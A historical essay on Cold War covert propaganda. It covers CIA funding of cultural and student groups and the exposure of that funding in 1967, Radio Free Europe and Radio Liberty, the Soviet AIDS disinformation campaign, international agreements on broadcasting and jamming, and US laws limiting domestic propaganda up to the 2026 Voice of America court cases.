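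This supports the CIA's view that tolerating dissent makes a front more convincing, but Soviet policy was changing in other ways too. The student union had also lost Western support by failing to condemn the mistreatment of Czech students during the communist takeover of 1948, and looser management alone would not have solved that problem.

### Who was using whom?

Historians disagree about how much control the CIA's money bought. In *The Cultural Cold War*, the British writer Frances Stonor Saunders argues that the agency manipulated Western intellectual life on a large scale. The historian Hugh Wilford thinks the front groups often pursued their own aims. His book *The Mighty Wurlitzer* takes its title from Wisner's boast that he could play those groups like a theatre organ. The scale of the effort is not in dispute. Almost every CIA station had officers who worked with unions, intellectuals,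 students or journalists, according to Warner's review of Wilford's book.

The files partly support both sides. Hook attacked communism without being told to, and nobody at the CIA wanted student resolutions against the Vietnam War. But Wisner could remove Lasky, and the agency could let the American branch of the Congress decline. Its strongest influence came from choosing whom to fund. Warner points out that the CIA had to choose among competing groups of anti-communists because it could not subsidise anti-communism in general. By supporting liberals and moderate socialists, it made them more prominent than conservative or more radical rivals who had to raise their own money. Writers could say exactly what they believed and still owe their large audience to a secret funding decision. Saunders's main concern therefore holds up against much of Wilford's evidence, though "manipulation" is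 a misleading word when people's views did not change.

Laqueur also claimed that the Congress had more freedom under the CIA than the big foundations would have allowed. This can be partly tested, because the Ford Foundation took over the Congress's funding in 1966 and a new president, Shepard Stone, replaced Josselson the following year. In 1969 Richard Krygier, who ran the Australian branch, wrote that "we have enjoyed much more freedom under Stone than before". Josselson had worried that the branch was too right-wing, whereas the new managers "don't seem to give a damn". Krygier did not mean this entirely as praise, and the organisation became steadily less important. His letter suggests that Laqueur was right about the Congress's energy under the CIA but wrong about its freedom. However, the letter describes only one branch's experience, and the scandal of 1967 had damaged the organisation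 in the meantime.

### Did it change anyone's mind?

Warner thinks the Congress's success outweighed the damage from its exposure. His main evidence is that by 1967 few serious observers still believed Soviet communism had advanced culture. He also credits the Congress with a good influence on dissidents in the Soviet bloc.

The first point is probably true, but the Congress was only one possible cause. Between 1950 and 1967 Western intellectuals also learned of Khrushchev's speech about Stalin's crimes and watched Soviet tanks crush the Hungarian revolt. The CIA did not track a comparison group of similar intellectuals whom the Congress had not reached, and one would be hard to find now because the Congress invited people who already tended to share its views.

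The agency's own judgements at the time are weaker evidence still. The officers in charge of the Congress had to apply each year to renew its funding, and these applications are an important source for what it achieved. In the 1955 application, they wrote that the Congress had "attained notable success" in drawing intellectuals into the fight against communism, but they had little reason to write anything else when they wanted more money. Warner was more detached, but he was a CIA historian who relied partly on interviews with people who had run the operations, and he dedicated his study to Josselson's memory.

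Opinions differed even inside the CIA. A review of Saunders's *The Cultural Cold War* in the agency's own journal complained that she did not discuss what the programmes had achieved. The reviewer conceded that this would be hard to measure, but guessed that the American labour organisers Irving Brown and Jay Lovestone had won over more West Europeans through trade unions than all the articles in *Encounter* had.

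The harm is just as hard to measure. Warner writes that the revelations did little harm to any prominent figure in the Congress, and the reputations of its best-known Western writers survived. Less famous people faced greater risks. Warner also reports that after the exposure, Ugandan authorities jailed the editor of an affiliated journal as a CIA agent, and someone firebombed the house of an editor in Japan.

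## What happened when hidden sponsors were revealed

In February 1967 a quarrel inside the US National Student Association led to the exposure of the CIA's secret funding of American private groups. The agency ended most of that funding within a year but continued similar work through foreign organisations and individuals. Some of the groups it had funded collapsed, while others survived with open funding.

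### How the secret came out

Philip Sherburne, the association's president until 1966, had told his chief fundraiser, Michael Wood, about the CIA's role. In September 1966 the next president, Eugene Groves, cut the budget and Wood lost his job. Soon afterwards Wood took a 50-page memo to *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine in San Francisco. By the magazine's account, he wanted to force the association to break with the CIA. Warner suspects he was taking revenge on the people who had fired him.

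Reporters at *Ramparts* checked the story by tracing the association's donors. They found a handful of foundations with no visible source of income, some linked to other groups long suspected of working with the CIA. The agency in turn compiled extensive reports on the magazine's staff to find out whether foreign money was behind the story, according to *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), a report by the U.S. Senate's Church Committee. One of the editors, Robert Scheer, had visited the Soviet-backed International Union of Students in Prague, a visit the article did not mention. He later insisted that the union had not steered the investigation.

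Groves learned of the article on New Year's Day 1967. He and Sherburne pleaded with Wood to retract his story, partly because they feared for an exchange student the association had sent to Poland. When this failed, Groves tried to go public before the magazine did. He wanted the government to admit its role, which he thought would protect the association's tax exemption and keep it eligible for open grants.

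On 13 February, *Ramparts* heard that Groves was about to make a statement and prepared a full-page advertisement for the next day's *New York Times*. *Times* reporter Neil Sheehan saw the advertisement in the newsroom, telephoned the association and read it to Groves, who confirmed that the CIA had funded the association's international work since the early 1950s. No American client of the agency had publicly admitted such funding before. The State Department confirmed the payments on 14 February, and *Ramparts* quickly published *A Short Account of International Student Politics and the Cold War* (1967), which Warner calls remarkably accurate.

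The CIA had funded many clients through the same foundations, so once one payment was officially confirmed, reporters could trace most of the others. On 16 February the student officers named six more bodies with CIA ties, and in less than a week newspapers had exposed dozens of academic, labour and cultural organisations.

Participants disagreed about what the relationship had been. The association's supervisory board accused the CIA of trapping members into secret work and estimated that the agency had provided 50% to 80% of the budget in most years. Twelve former association presidents replied in a public letter that they had cooperated knowingly and kept their independence. The uproar eased after Senator Robert Kennedy said that the agency had informed both him and President Kennedy, which ended speculation about a rogue operation.

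### The ban and its limits

President Lyndon Johnson appointed Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach, welfare secretary John Gardner, and CIA director Richard Helms to review the CIA's dealings with private groups. Katzenbach later testified that Johnson also wanted to head off a full congressional investigation. Johnson expected Gardner to want to stop everything and Helms to want to continue everything, leaving Katzenbach to find a middle position. In a progress report, *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach) to President Johnson*, Katzenbach described the first task as "how to sweep up the broken china".

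On 29 March 1967 Johnson accepted the committee's main recommendation, the ban on covert federal aid to American educational and voluntary bodies. In the text sent to him with *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Cater) to President Johnson*, the committee argued that secret aid made it look as if the government was steering private groups, and that people abroad needed to know such groups really were private.

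A footnote in the report allowed exceptions to the ban on aid for overriding reasons of national security, if the secretaries of state and defence both approved. It allowed none for educational, philanthropic or cultural organisations. Helms signed the report but asked for looser wording. In *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*, he proposed ending the aid as quickly as national security permitted instead of banning it outright. Two White House aides told Johnson that Helms's changes would cripple the report.

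The ban covered only American educational and voluntary organisations. In May 1967 Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the CIA's covert operations, wrote to officers overseas that "we are now in a different ballgame". He explained that they could still keep secret relationships with American businesses and secretly fund international organisations based abroad.

The CIA prepared for the deadline of 31 December 1967 with "surge funding", large advance payments that kept some groups going for up to two years. The 303 Committee, the senior officials who approved covert operations, reviewed about 34 major projects and approved these payments for most of them. It moved a few projects abroad so that they could continue "without violating the Katzenbach guidance in fact or in spirit", according to *Memorandum From the Secretary of the 303 Committee (Jessup)*. The claim about the spirit is doubtful, because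 audiences abroad still could not tell who was paying. The agency also kept funding a foreign news service, several international trade union bodies and a press institute with correspondents around the world.

The Church Committee found no violations of the ban, but it concluded that Katzenbach's committee and the CIA had treated the affair mainly as a security problem. Many of the new restrictions seemed designed to prevent further leaks. The ban also had no firm legal status, since Johnson had adopted it as policy without issuing an executive order or asking Congress to pass a law.

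#### The search for an open replacement

Katzenbach's committee also recommended a new organization to fund worthwhile private groups openly. The committee suggested copying the British Council, which received 90% of its money from the government but had mostly private citizens on its governing body. Johnson asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk to lead a larger committee of officials, members of Congress and private citizens to work out the details.

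Rusk's committee was too divided to meet its December 1967 deadline. When it reported in May 1968, it rejected the British model and saw no need for a special arrangement to replace the CIA's money. It instead proposed a commission of 15 private citizens that would spend about $25 million a year on development work such as farm cooperatives and credit unions. The State Department's *Report to the President of the Committee on Overseas Voluntary Activities* includes a comment from committee member Senator Richard Russell that the CIA's support had been far less sinister than critics claimed.

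The proposal came out during a presidential primary campaign and was not adopted. Warner thinks the committee had trouble deciding which American political views deserved public money. The CIA could favour liberals and moderate socialists because nobody outside a small circle could object. After the exposure, conservatives complained that the agency had funded the wrong people, and radicals complained that it had kept student politics moderate. An open fund would have faced both complaints every year. Congress did not create one until 1983, when it set up the National Endowment for Democracy.

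### What became of the groups

The student association looked close to collapse for a few weeks. The tax authorities withdrew its exemption, and the draft board refused deferments for six of its staff. Both decisions had been in preparation before the story broke, though many members suspected revenge. The association soon recovered. Its membership rose from 330 colleges to 354 within months, and several government departments gave it open grants. Its former sponsor, the CIA, had promised to subsidise a 15-year rent-free lease on its headquarters. The CIA could no longer pay, but it did not want the embarrassment of evicting students in court, so the association took over the mortgage and got the building for about half its value.

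The International Student Conference, the Western rival to the Soviet-backed student union, fell apart in April 1969, leaving the union without a serious competitor. The CIA had given the American student association roughly $3.5 million, largely to make this conference effective. The association survived the exposure, but the agency's main purpose in funding it was defeated.

The Congress for Cultural Freedom's ties to the CIA became public in stages. In April 1966 a *New York Times* series linked it to the agency, which immediately caused trouble for its affiliates in India and the Middle East. The CIA ended its support that September, and the Ford Foundation took over. In May 1967, three months after the *Ramparts* story, the former CIA officer Thomas Braden wrote in a popular magazine that the agency had placed agents in the Congress and in the offices of *Encounter*. The poet Stephen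 Spender, *Encounter*'s British co-editor, resigned in protest, and the Indian government ordered an investigation.

Members who had not known about the money had to either admit they had been suspicious and explain why they had never asked, or deny any suspicion and look naive. Warner thinks this dilemma sapped the Congress's morale. Its general assembly condemned the CIA, defended the Congress's work and renamed the organisation the International Association for Cultural Freedom. Ford's money ran out at the end of 1972, and the association dissolved itself in early 1979.

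It is hard to say how much of this decline the exposure caused. The Congress also lost Michael Josselson, who had held it together, and by the late 1960s fewer intellectuals needed persuading that Soviet communism was repressive. But the Congress relied mainly on its reputation for independence, so it had more to lose from exposure than a student federation that also had work to do at home. The exposure probably also did damage abroad beyond the groups themselves. Soviet propagandists quickly took up the story, and by April 1967 the State Department was briefing its embassies on their efforts, according to Langbart.

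### The radio stations and the Senate

Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty presented themselves as private American organisations, so the ban seemed to apply to them. Helms had warned that the CIA would have to break the new rule or close Radio Free Europe. According to State Department documents, the government gave the two stations $49 million in lump sums in December 1967, which technically ended the CIA's financial role before the deadline but left the next administration free to resume it. The CIA did resume its funding, which continued until June 1971.

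On 25 January 1971 Senator Clifford Case told the Senate that the CIA was secretly funding both stations, which many people in Washington already believed. Case wanted Congress to pay for them openly. J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to close them, and Time's *Turning Off the Radios* quotes him consigning them to "the graveyard of cold war relics". He thought they harmed relations with communist countries.

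He nearly succeeded. In June 1971 the CIA's acting director told Radio Liberty's president to prepare to shut the station down (Cushman 1971, *Letter, R.E. Cushman, Jr., to Howland H. Sargeant*). Congress found temporary money at the last minute. In July Fulbright's committee voted to replace the CIA's funding with $35 million of open support, but rejected President Richard Nixon's plan for a government-financed private corporation to supervise the stations (Reuters, *U.S. radio in Europe*, Papers Past).

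By early 1972 the Senate and the House had passed different bills and could not agree on a compromise. The Senate wanted the State Department to supervise the stations for the rest of the financial year, while the House wanted a nine-member panel to do it for two years. Few senators sided with Fulbright when the Senate approved the money by 65 votes to 6 in March (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 539*, 1972) and the following year's by 59 to 2 in June.

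The end of secrecy did not drive away Polish listeners. The table sets the stations' funding beside the share of Poles who listened every week, using the figures Lipien gives:

| | Who paid for Radio Free Europe | Radio Free Europe | Voice of America |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | CIA, secretly | 50% | Just over 10% |
| 1971 | CIA until June, then Congress | 80% | 20% |
| 1970s in general | Mostly Congress, openly | 40–50% | 10–20% |

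Voice of America's audience also grew in 1971, so that year's unrest in Poland is a better explanation for the jump in Radio Free Europe's audience than what Case told the Senate. It is more useful to compare 1969 with the rest of the 1970s, when Radio Free Europe's sponsor was openly named and the station kept most of its audience.

These figures suggest that Poles cared more about what the station broadcast than about who paid for it, but they do not prove it. Communist media had attacked Radio Free Europe as a tool of American intelligence for years, so many listeners may never have believed it was private and may have learned little from the news from Washington. Others may have trusted the station less but kept listening because the main domestic alternative was censored news. There is also no comparison group of Poles who had not heard about the CIA funding.

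The cover story may have deceived Americans more than Poles. Lipien reproduces a 1960 magazine advertisement that asked readers for "truth dollars" and described Radio Free Europe as "a private organization that depends on your dollars", though the CIA was already providing almost all of its money.

### Academics, books and journalists

The Church Committee, which investigated the CIA in 1975 and 1976, found that the agency had interpreted the 1967 ban as covering institutions but not individuals. The CIA was secretly using several hundred American academics at more than 100 colleges and institutes. Most made introductions or passed on leads, and some occasionally wrote books or other material for propaganda abroad. At most of these institutions, nobody else knew about the relationship.

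By the end of 1967, the CIA had produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books, often without the author's knowledge. They ranged from books about safaris to a Swahili translation of Machiavelli. After the exposure, FitzGerald ordered his staff to stop publishing in the United States. The agency then published about 250 more books abroad, most of them in foreign languages.

Material published abroad could still reach Americans. The CIA called this "fallout", and FitzGerald ruled that it was "inevitable and consequently permissible". In September 1970 the agency noted that its propaganda themes about Chile's presidential election had appeared in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. In 1974 and 1975 it paid $170,000 a year towards the publications of a Vietnamese institution. The Vietnamese embassy sent the institution's magazine to every member of Congress while Congress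 was debating American involvement in Vietnam.

The committee wanted the CIA to tell university presidents about any academics it used, but it opposed a legal ban, which it thought would be unenforceable and would itself be an intrusion. The committee's evidence was incomplete because the CIA withheld many names and titles from after 1967, though it gave almost full access to earlier files.

#### The rules on journalists

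Until February 1976 the CIA had secret relationships with about 50 American journalists and other employees of US media organisations. About half of them received money. It tightened its rules in three steps:

| Date | New rule | What the CIA could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | As a general policy, make no secret use of staff at major US news organisations | Use freelancers, occasional correspondents and some staff of smaller publications |
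| February 1976 | Make no paid or contractual arrangement with any correspondent accredited to a US news organisation | Use unaccredited writers and accept unpaid information |
| 1977 | Make no intelligence use of accredited US journalists, and do not use US news organisations as cover | Use foreign journalists, and make exceptions with the director's approval |

The CIA expected the 1976 rule to end fewer than half of the 50 relationships. Stansfield Turner, the director who signed the 1977 rule, refused a request from American newspaper editors to also protect foreign journalists. He replied that American reporters had a special constitutional status and that no law stopped the agency from working with foreign ones, according to Hernandez in *CIA OK to Use Foreign Journalists*.

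The power to make exceptions attracted little attention until 1996, though Turner pointed out in Editor & Publisher's *Posing as Journalists* that it had never been a secret. John Deutch, the director at the time, defended it in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *CIA's Use of Journalists and Clergy in Intelligence Operations* (1996). He testified that he had never used it but could imagine needing a journalist's help to save hostages or stop a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The journalist Terry Anderson also testified. His kidnappers had held him for about six years because they thought he was a CIA spy. A rule that allowed secret exceptions could do little to protect people like him, since no kidnapper could check whether one had been made. Congress later put the ban into law, again with a waiver.

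All these rules protected American institutions and, less successfully, American readers. A Chilean or Vietnamese newspaper reader gained almost nothing from them.

### The Soviet AIDS story

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from a well-known American scientist. The writer claimed that the US military had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. The claim attracted little attention until October 1985, when the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated it. Because the weekly cited the Indian newspaper, Moscow could present its own story as a report from abroad.

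In 1986 Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, supplied a scientific-sounding argument that Fort Detrick researchers had combined two existing viruses. His paper circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe, and that October the *Sunday Express* in London put the story on its front page. By late 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries and 30 languages. Historians still disagree about how far intelligence services directed Segal, who seems to have believed his theory.

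The story worked partly because it built on a real biological weapons programme, which the United States had run at Fort Detrick until 1969. Ladislav Bittman, a former Soviet bloc disinformation officer, recommended this approach. *What's Old Is New Again*, a study of Soviet disinformation and the American response, reports that he looked for existing grievances to amplify instead of inventing a "big lie".

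The American response came from the Active Measures Working Group, which the Reagan administration had set up in 1981. It had about 20 officials from different departments, while the KGB's foreign intelligence arm had about 15,000 officers, all required to take part in active measures. The group collected examples of the AIDS story from around the world, traced them to the *Patriot* letter and set out the scientific evidence against the story. It could also point out that the Soviet Union's leading AIDS researcher, Viktor Zhdanov, had publicly ridiculed the idea. The State Department published the findings in *Soviet Influence Activities* in August 1987.

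Mikhail Gorbachev complained about that report to Secretary of State George Shultz in October 1987. A week later two prominent Soviet scientists disowned the AIDS story in the government newspaper *Izvestia*, and the story soon appeared much less often in the Soviet press. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged the KGB's part in the campaign.

The documentation was probably not enough by itself. American officials had been protesting and publishing rebuttals for at least a year while the story kept spreading. But by 1987 Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington, and American health officials had made clear that the campaign stood in the way of joint AIDS research. The Working Group's evidence let American officials demand that Moscow stop spreading a specific story, and Moscow could no longer plausibly deny its role. Other false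 stories continued, including one that Americans were adopting Latin American children to harvest their organs.

### When exposure changed conduct

Exposure alone achieved little in 1964. After Congressman Wright Patman's disclosures, a senior officer on the CIA's covert action staff concluded that the agency should keep using foundations, but "more professionally and extensively".

The later cases differed because someone outside the operation could impose consequences on the sponsor. Johnson ordered an end to the subsidies in 1967, Congress refused to let the CIA keep paying for the radio stations in 1971, and American officials could withhold cooperation from Moscow in 1987. Each time, the sponsor gave up the activity that others had objected to, but in 1967 and 1987 it continued closely related work that the objections did not cover. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and operations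 that nobody exposed might show a different pattern.

Public exposure cannot have forced Britain to close its Information Research Department, because David Owen closed it in 1977 and British newspapers did not describe it to the public until January 1978. The American scandals may have made officials more nervous about the story coming out, and the department's budget and staff had been shrinking for years. Part of its work passed to a smaller unit in the Foreign Office, so even in this case the change in conduct was incomplete.

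## Which rules emerged and which were kept

Between 1936 and 1982, governments adopted a treaty on broadcasting, several United Nations texts and a European accord, all meant to regulate cross-border propaganda. These agreements had little visible effect on what states broadcast or jammed. The United States also passed laws to protect Americans from their own government's persuasion, and those laws mostly held for decades but have been under strain since 2025. Courts have enforced the most important of them, but Voice of America now broadcasts in eight languages, down from 49.

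### Free flow against non-interference

Western governments defended the free flow of information and held that people had a right to listen to any station "regardless of frontiers", as the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights put it. The Soviet Union appealed to non-interference, the principle that each state decides how its own society works. On that view, a foreign station that tries to change a society violates the state's sovereignty, and jamming it is self-defence. A law article by Kessler (1985) quotes an earlier study that framed the dispute as whether radio waves should pass freely through every country's airspace or whether each state may stop them at the border.

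Many governments outside the Soviet bloc had some sympathy with non-interference because they received far more foreign propaganda than they could send. In a debate recorded by the UN General Assembly (1961), Nicaragua, then an American ally, argued that small countries could not defend themselves against war propaganda from large ones.

The United States did not always follow its own principle. A 1962 law required the post office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1965, a remedy that Soviet courts could not have given listeners to Radio Liberty.

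| Text | Who accepted it | Main demand | How a breach would show | Did states comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva convention, 1936 | 28 signatories, without Germany, Italy or the United States | No broadcasts that incite unrest or war, or that the broadcaster should know are false | Recordings, plus proof of incitement or knowledge | Little sign that it restrained anyone |
| UN resolution on war propaganda, 1947 | Adopted without a vote | Condemns propaganda likely to threaten peace | Only by judging its likely effect | Nobody was in charge of checking |
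| UN resolution on jamming, 1950 | 49 votes to 5 | No jamming, and no slander of other peoples | Jamming is audible, but slander had no agreed test | Soviet jamming continued |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 20, 1966 | States that joined the Covenant, some with reservations | Ban war propaganda by law | Look for a law, then for prosecutions | Some passed laws, but rarely a check on themselves |
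| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | 35 states, including both superpowers | More exchange of information, and no intervention in internal affairs | Monitoring of signals | Jamming of Radio Liberty continued until November 1988 |
| UN declaration on non-interference, 1981 | 120 to 22, with 6 abstentions | No hostile propaganda meant to interfere | Requires proof of purpose | Both blocs carried on |
| UN principles on satellite television, 1982 | 107 to 13, with 13 abstentions | Consult and agree with receiving countries first | Satellite services are hard to hide | Leading Western states had voted against it |

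### The 1936 convention

The oldest of these texts, the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (League of Nations, 1937), was also one of the strictest. It was an attempt to prevent the harm described in *The Political Use of the Radio* (Grandin, 1939), which said that broadcasting "serves often to incite hatred throughout the world". Members had to stop any broadcast likely to incite people in another member's territory against internal order. They also had to stop statements that damaged international understanding if the broadcaster knew, or should have known, that they were false. Members had to correct errors quickly and apply these rules to private stations as well as their own. If diplomacy failed, one side could take the other to arbitration or to court.

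The governments that most worried the others did not join the convention. In March 1938 the British prime minister told Parliament that neither Germany nor Italy had signed it, according to Hansard (1938). The Soviet Union signed it but did not ratify it. Belgium declared that the convention did not affect any right it had to jam improper broadcasts. No dispute under the convention reached the international court in The Hague.

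For most of the Cold War, therefore, the convention bound Britain and France but neither superpower. It forbade the kind of broadcast Radio Free Europe made in 1956, when it gave instructions for a petrol bomb, but the United States had never agreed to it. The UN General Assembly, in *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1954), asked for a protocol requiring members to refrain from both slander and jamming, which would have given each side half of what it wanted. The UN's record of the treaty lists no such protocol.

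Few of the drafters could have expected the treaty's new members in the 1980s. The United Nations' *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, the official list of members and their reservations, records that the Soviet ratification arrived in October 1982. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Afghanistan and Mongolia followed. All six refused to let another state take them to court without their consent. The Soviet Union also declared that it kept the right "to take any measures to preserve its interests", which was broad enough to cover jamming. Britain replied that if the declaration changed the treaty's legal effect, it would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

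Meanwhile the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice that they were leaving. Britain may have left because Moscow could now use the treaty against Western stations, but that does not seem to explain every departure. The Dutch gave notice 18 days before the Soviet ratification arrived, and France explained that its new broadcasting law appeared incompatible with the convention. A democracy cannot easily promise what its broadcasters will say once it no longer controls them. The convention remains in force, and Liberia joined as recently as 2005.

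### Agreement without definitions

In 1947 the Soviet Union asked the UN to condemn war propaganda, which it accused Americans in particular of spreading. Its draft would have called on every country to make such propaganda a crime. According to the committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *Measures to be taken against propaganda* (1947), delegates rejected that paragraph by 42 votes to 6 and then approved a compromise by 56 to 0, with the Soviet Union and the United States both in favour. The compromise condemned propaganda "designed or likely to provoke or encourage" a threat to peace, but it did not define the term or appoint anyone to apply it. It also asked governments to promote friendly relations "by all means of publicity and propaganda available to them".

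The 1950 resolution on jamming was more specific. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the debate, the US delegate, Edith Sampson, called jamming a flagrant violation of freedom of information and pointed out that Nazi Germany had used it to hide Soviet victories from its people. By the American delegation's account, the Soviet delegates attacked Voice of America for false and subversive reports but did not specifically defend jamming.

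Arab, Indian and some Latin American delegates found the draft one-sided, so they added a request that governments refrain from "unfair attacks or slanders". The United States accepted this to win a larger majority, according to the position paper in the U.S. State Department's *Freedom of Information* (1950). It voted against a Lebanese amendment on "false or distorted reports", partly because a government could cite the amendment to justify jamming. The concern was reasonable, but the United States had helped defeat a rule against the kind of material it later accused Moscow of spreading. The final vote was 49 to 5, according to the UN General Assembly's *Freedom of information* (1950), but the Soviet Union continued jamming.

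The UN had refused to ban war propaganda in 1947, but Article 20 of the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) did so: "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." The Covenant took effect in 1976 and is a binding treaty, unlike the resolutions. The Soviet Union accepted the article, having already outlawed war propaganda in 1951, and repeated the ban in its 1977 constitution. It never enforced these rules against itself, and its press justified the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Several Western countries, including the Nordic states, entered reservations because they feared that the article would restrict free speech. The United States also entered a reservation when it ratified the Covenant in 1992. Without one, American courts might have had to apply the article.

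The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was a political agreement between the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all the countries of Europe. The signatories noted that radio broadcasting was expanding and expressed "the hope" that this would continue. The Los Angeles Times later wrote that the accord banned jamming, but the text does not go that far. The signatories also promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs, so each side could quote the accord against the other.

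In the early 1980s, supporters of non-interference had a majority at the UN. The 1981 declaration gave states a duty to abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in another country. The Soviet bloc supported it, and the United States and most of its allies voted against it. Nineteen months later, the *Patriot* in New Delhi published an anonymous letter claiming that the American military had created AIDS. The declaration covered such a campaign well, but it was not binding, and anyone accusing a state of violating it would have had to prove who was behind the letter.

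The 1982 principles on satellite television would have required a state to consult the receiving countries and reach agreements with them before starting a service aimed at their homes. Supporters thought this would protect the cultures of countries that could not afford satellites, while opponents, including the United States and Britain, thought it would give censors a veto. The UN had passed its earlier agreements on space by consensus. The lack of consensus on these principles mattered because the opponents included the countries best able to launch such services.

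### The diplomacy of jamming

Jamming is a good test of these promises because listeners can hear it and monitoring stations can log which frequencies it blocks and when it starts and stops. Parta dates the jamming of Voice of America from February 1948 and of the BBC from April that year. Pauses in the jamming followed political changes. It paused in 1963 as Moscow and Washington were negotiating a nuclear test ban, and again in 1973 with détente, the relaxation of East-West tension in the early 1970s.

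The second pause in jamming began two years before the Helsinki accord and ended five years after it, so the accord explains neither date well. Jamming returned in August 1980, as strikes spread through Poland. This fits the finding in *Jamming and the Law of International Communications* that jamming followed particular crises even more closely than it followed East-West relations in general.

During détente, the Soviet Union also kept blocking Radio Liberty, which concentrated on Soviet affairs, even as it let its citizens hear official American and British stations. It was negotiating how much it would interfere with broadcasts, without accepting that its citizens had a right to listen.

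By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union were bargaining explicitly over radio broadcasts. Charles Wick, head of the US Information Agency, had proposed that each country buy airtime on the other's medium-wave stations. The Heritage Foundation's *Escaping the Soviet Radio Trap* argues that he misunderstood the Soviet reply. It offered to stop jamming Voice of America in return for Soviet broadcasts inside the United States, but did not mention American airtime in the Soviet Union. Other American officials were dismayed, since Washington had spent years protesting against the jamming of all Western stations. A deal for Voice of America alone would have treated the right to listen as something Moscow could grant one station at a time in exchange for concessions.

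Soviet leaders were reviewing their jamming system at the same time. *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov* (September 1986) listed eight jammed stations, including those of Israel, China and Korea. Long-range jamming covered only about 30% of Soviet territory, and local transmitters covered 81 cities up to 30 kilometres out. When the Soviet Union stopped jamming the BBC in January 1987, it used the freed transmitters to jam Deutsche Welle and Radio Liberty. After it stopped jamming Voice of America that May, it also used some of those transmitters against Radio Liberty and Radio Free Europe.

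In November 1988 the Soviet Union shut down between 2,000 and 2,500 jamming devices, according to an American engineer in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stop Jamming Radio Liberty 1st Time in 38 Years*. Radio Free Europe's monitors still found jamming of its programmes to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet Union, the main offender, had largely stopped jamming by the time the Helsinki states agreed on a clear rule. At Vienna, two months after the shutdown, they promised that people could receive foreign radio "directly and normally".

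The rule did not end jamming elsewhere. In 2011 five international broadcasters complained of interference with Persian-language satellite channels, and satellite operators traced it to Iran, according to BBG's *International Broadcasters Call For Action Over Jamming* (2011). As before, finding the source was easier than stopping the interference, because the broadcasters could only call on regulators to act.

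### American limits on American persuasion

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised the State Department to inform foreign audiences about the United States. At first it let journalists and members of Congress inspect the material within the country. Congress explicitly banned domestic distribution in 1972, and in 1985 it forbade the US Information Agency to spend money on influencing American opinion.

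The ban on distribution made less sense once Voice of America had a website. Any American could read a report there, but the agency could not give a copy to an American radio station. A law that President Barack Obama signed in January 2013 allowed the State Department and the broadcasters to supply their material within the United States on request, but kept the ban on spending their money to influence American opinion. Some critics overstated the change when they said it had legalised domestic propaganda. A better criticism is that the remaining ban applied only to the State Department and the broadcasters, and not to others such as the armed forces.

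Other laws protect what the broadcasters report. The Voice of America charter, which staff drafted around 1960 and Congress made law in 1976, requires news that is "accurate, objective, and comprehensive". The station must also represent all of American society, and present US policy clearly along with responsible discussion of it. These duties can conflict when a policy is failing, so it matters who controls the content. In the broadcasting law of 1994, Congress included an editorial firewall, a rule that stops officials from directing the content of a medium the state pays for. In 2020 the head of the parent agency, Michael Pack, repealed a regulation that spelled out the firewall. Congress responded by requiring a bipartisan board to approve the hiring and firing of the heads of the networks.

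The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress created in 1983, openly took over some of the work that the CIA had once funded secretly. It is a private, publicly funded body that publishes its grants. It avoided the Rusk committee's quarrel over which American views to support by sharing much of its money among four institutes, linked to the Republicans, the Democrats, business and the trade unions. A foreign government may still object to even a public grant, and a recipient in a dictatorship may need its name kept private. But Americans can at least see what the programme is and argue about it every year.

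A 1991 law forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Because the ban depends on intent, it leaves room for propaganda planted abroad to influence Americans as a side effect. Breaches are also hard for outsiders to detect, because the law relies on written presidential approval and reports to the intelligence committees of Congress. The public has to trust a few members who cannot discuss most of what they learn.

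In the 1980s, the State Department's Office of Public Diplomacy for Latin America broke domestic limits. It arranged for outside writers to publish articles supporting the Nicaraguan rebels and did not disclose its role. In 1987 Congress's auditors called this prohibited covert propaganda, and the office closed within months.

### American broadcasting since 2025

On 14 March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), to cut its work to the legal minimum. The agency put 1,042 employees on leave and took Voice of America off the air. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which filed briefs supporting the broadcasters, reports in *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026) that officials justified the cuts partly by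 objecting to the networks' coverage. That justification matters because the firewall exists to keep officials' opinions of the coverage out of such decisions.

The courts have mostly ruled against the government. In March 2026 Judge Royce Lamberth ordered it to undo the cuts. Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, which supporters of the station compiled, shows how slowly that has gone:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
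|---|---|
| 15 September | Lamberth asks government lawyers, "Why have you refused to tell me what happened to the agency?" |
| 18 September | He orders the agency to document its authority for running Voice of America at a much lower level |
| 25 September | The State Department's inspector general finds that the agency could not show it had properly weighed the costs and benefits |
| 5 October | The main English website returns after almost 19 months, with translated stories |
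| 13 October | The government argues that parts of the lawsuits no longer matter because its policies have changed |

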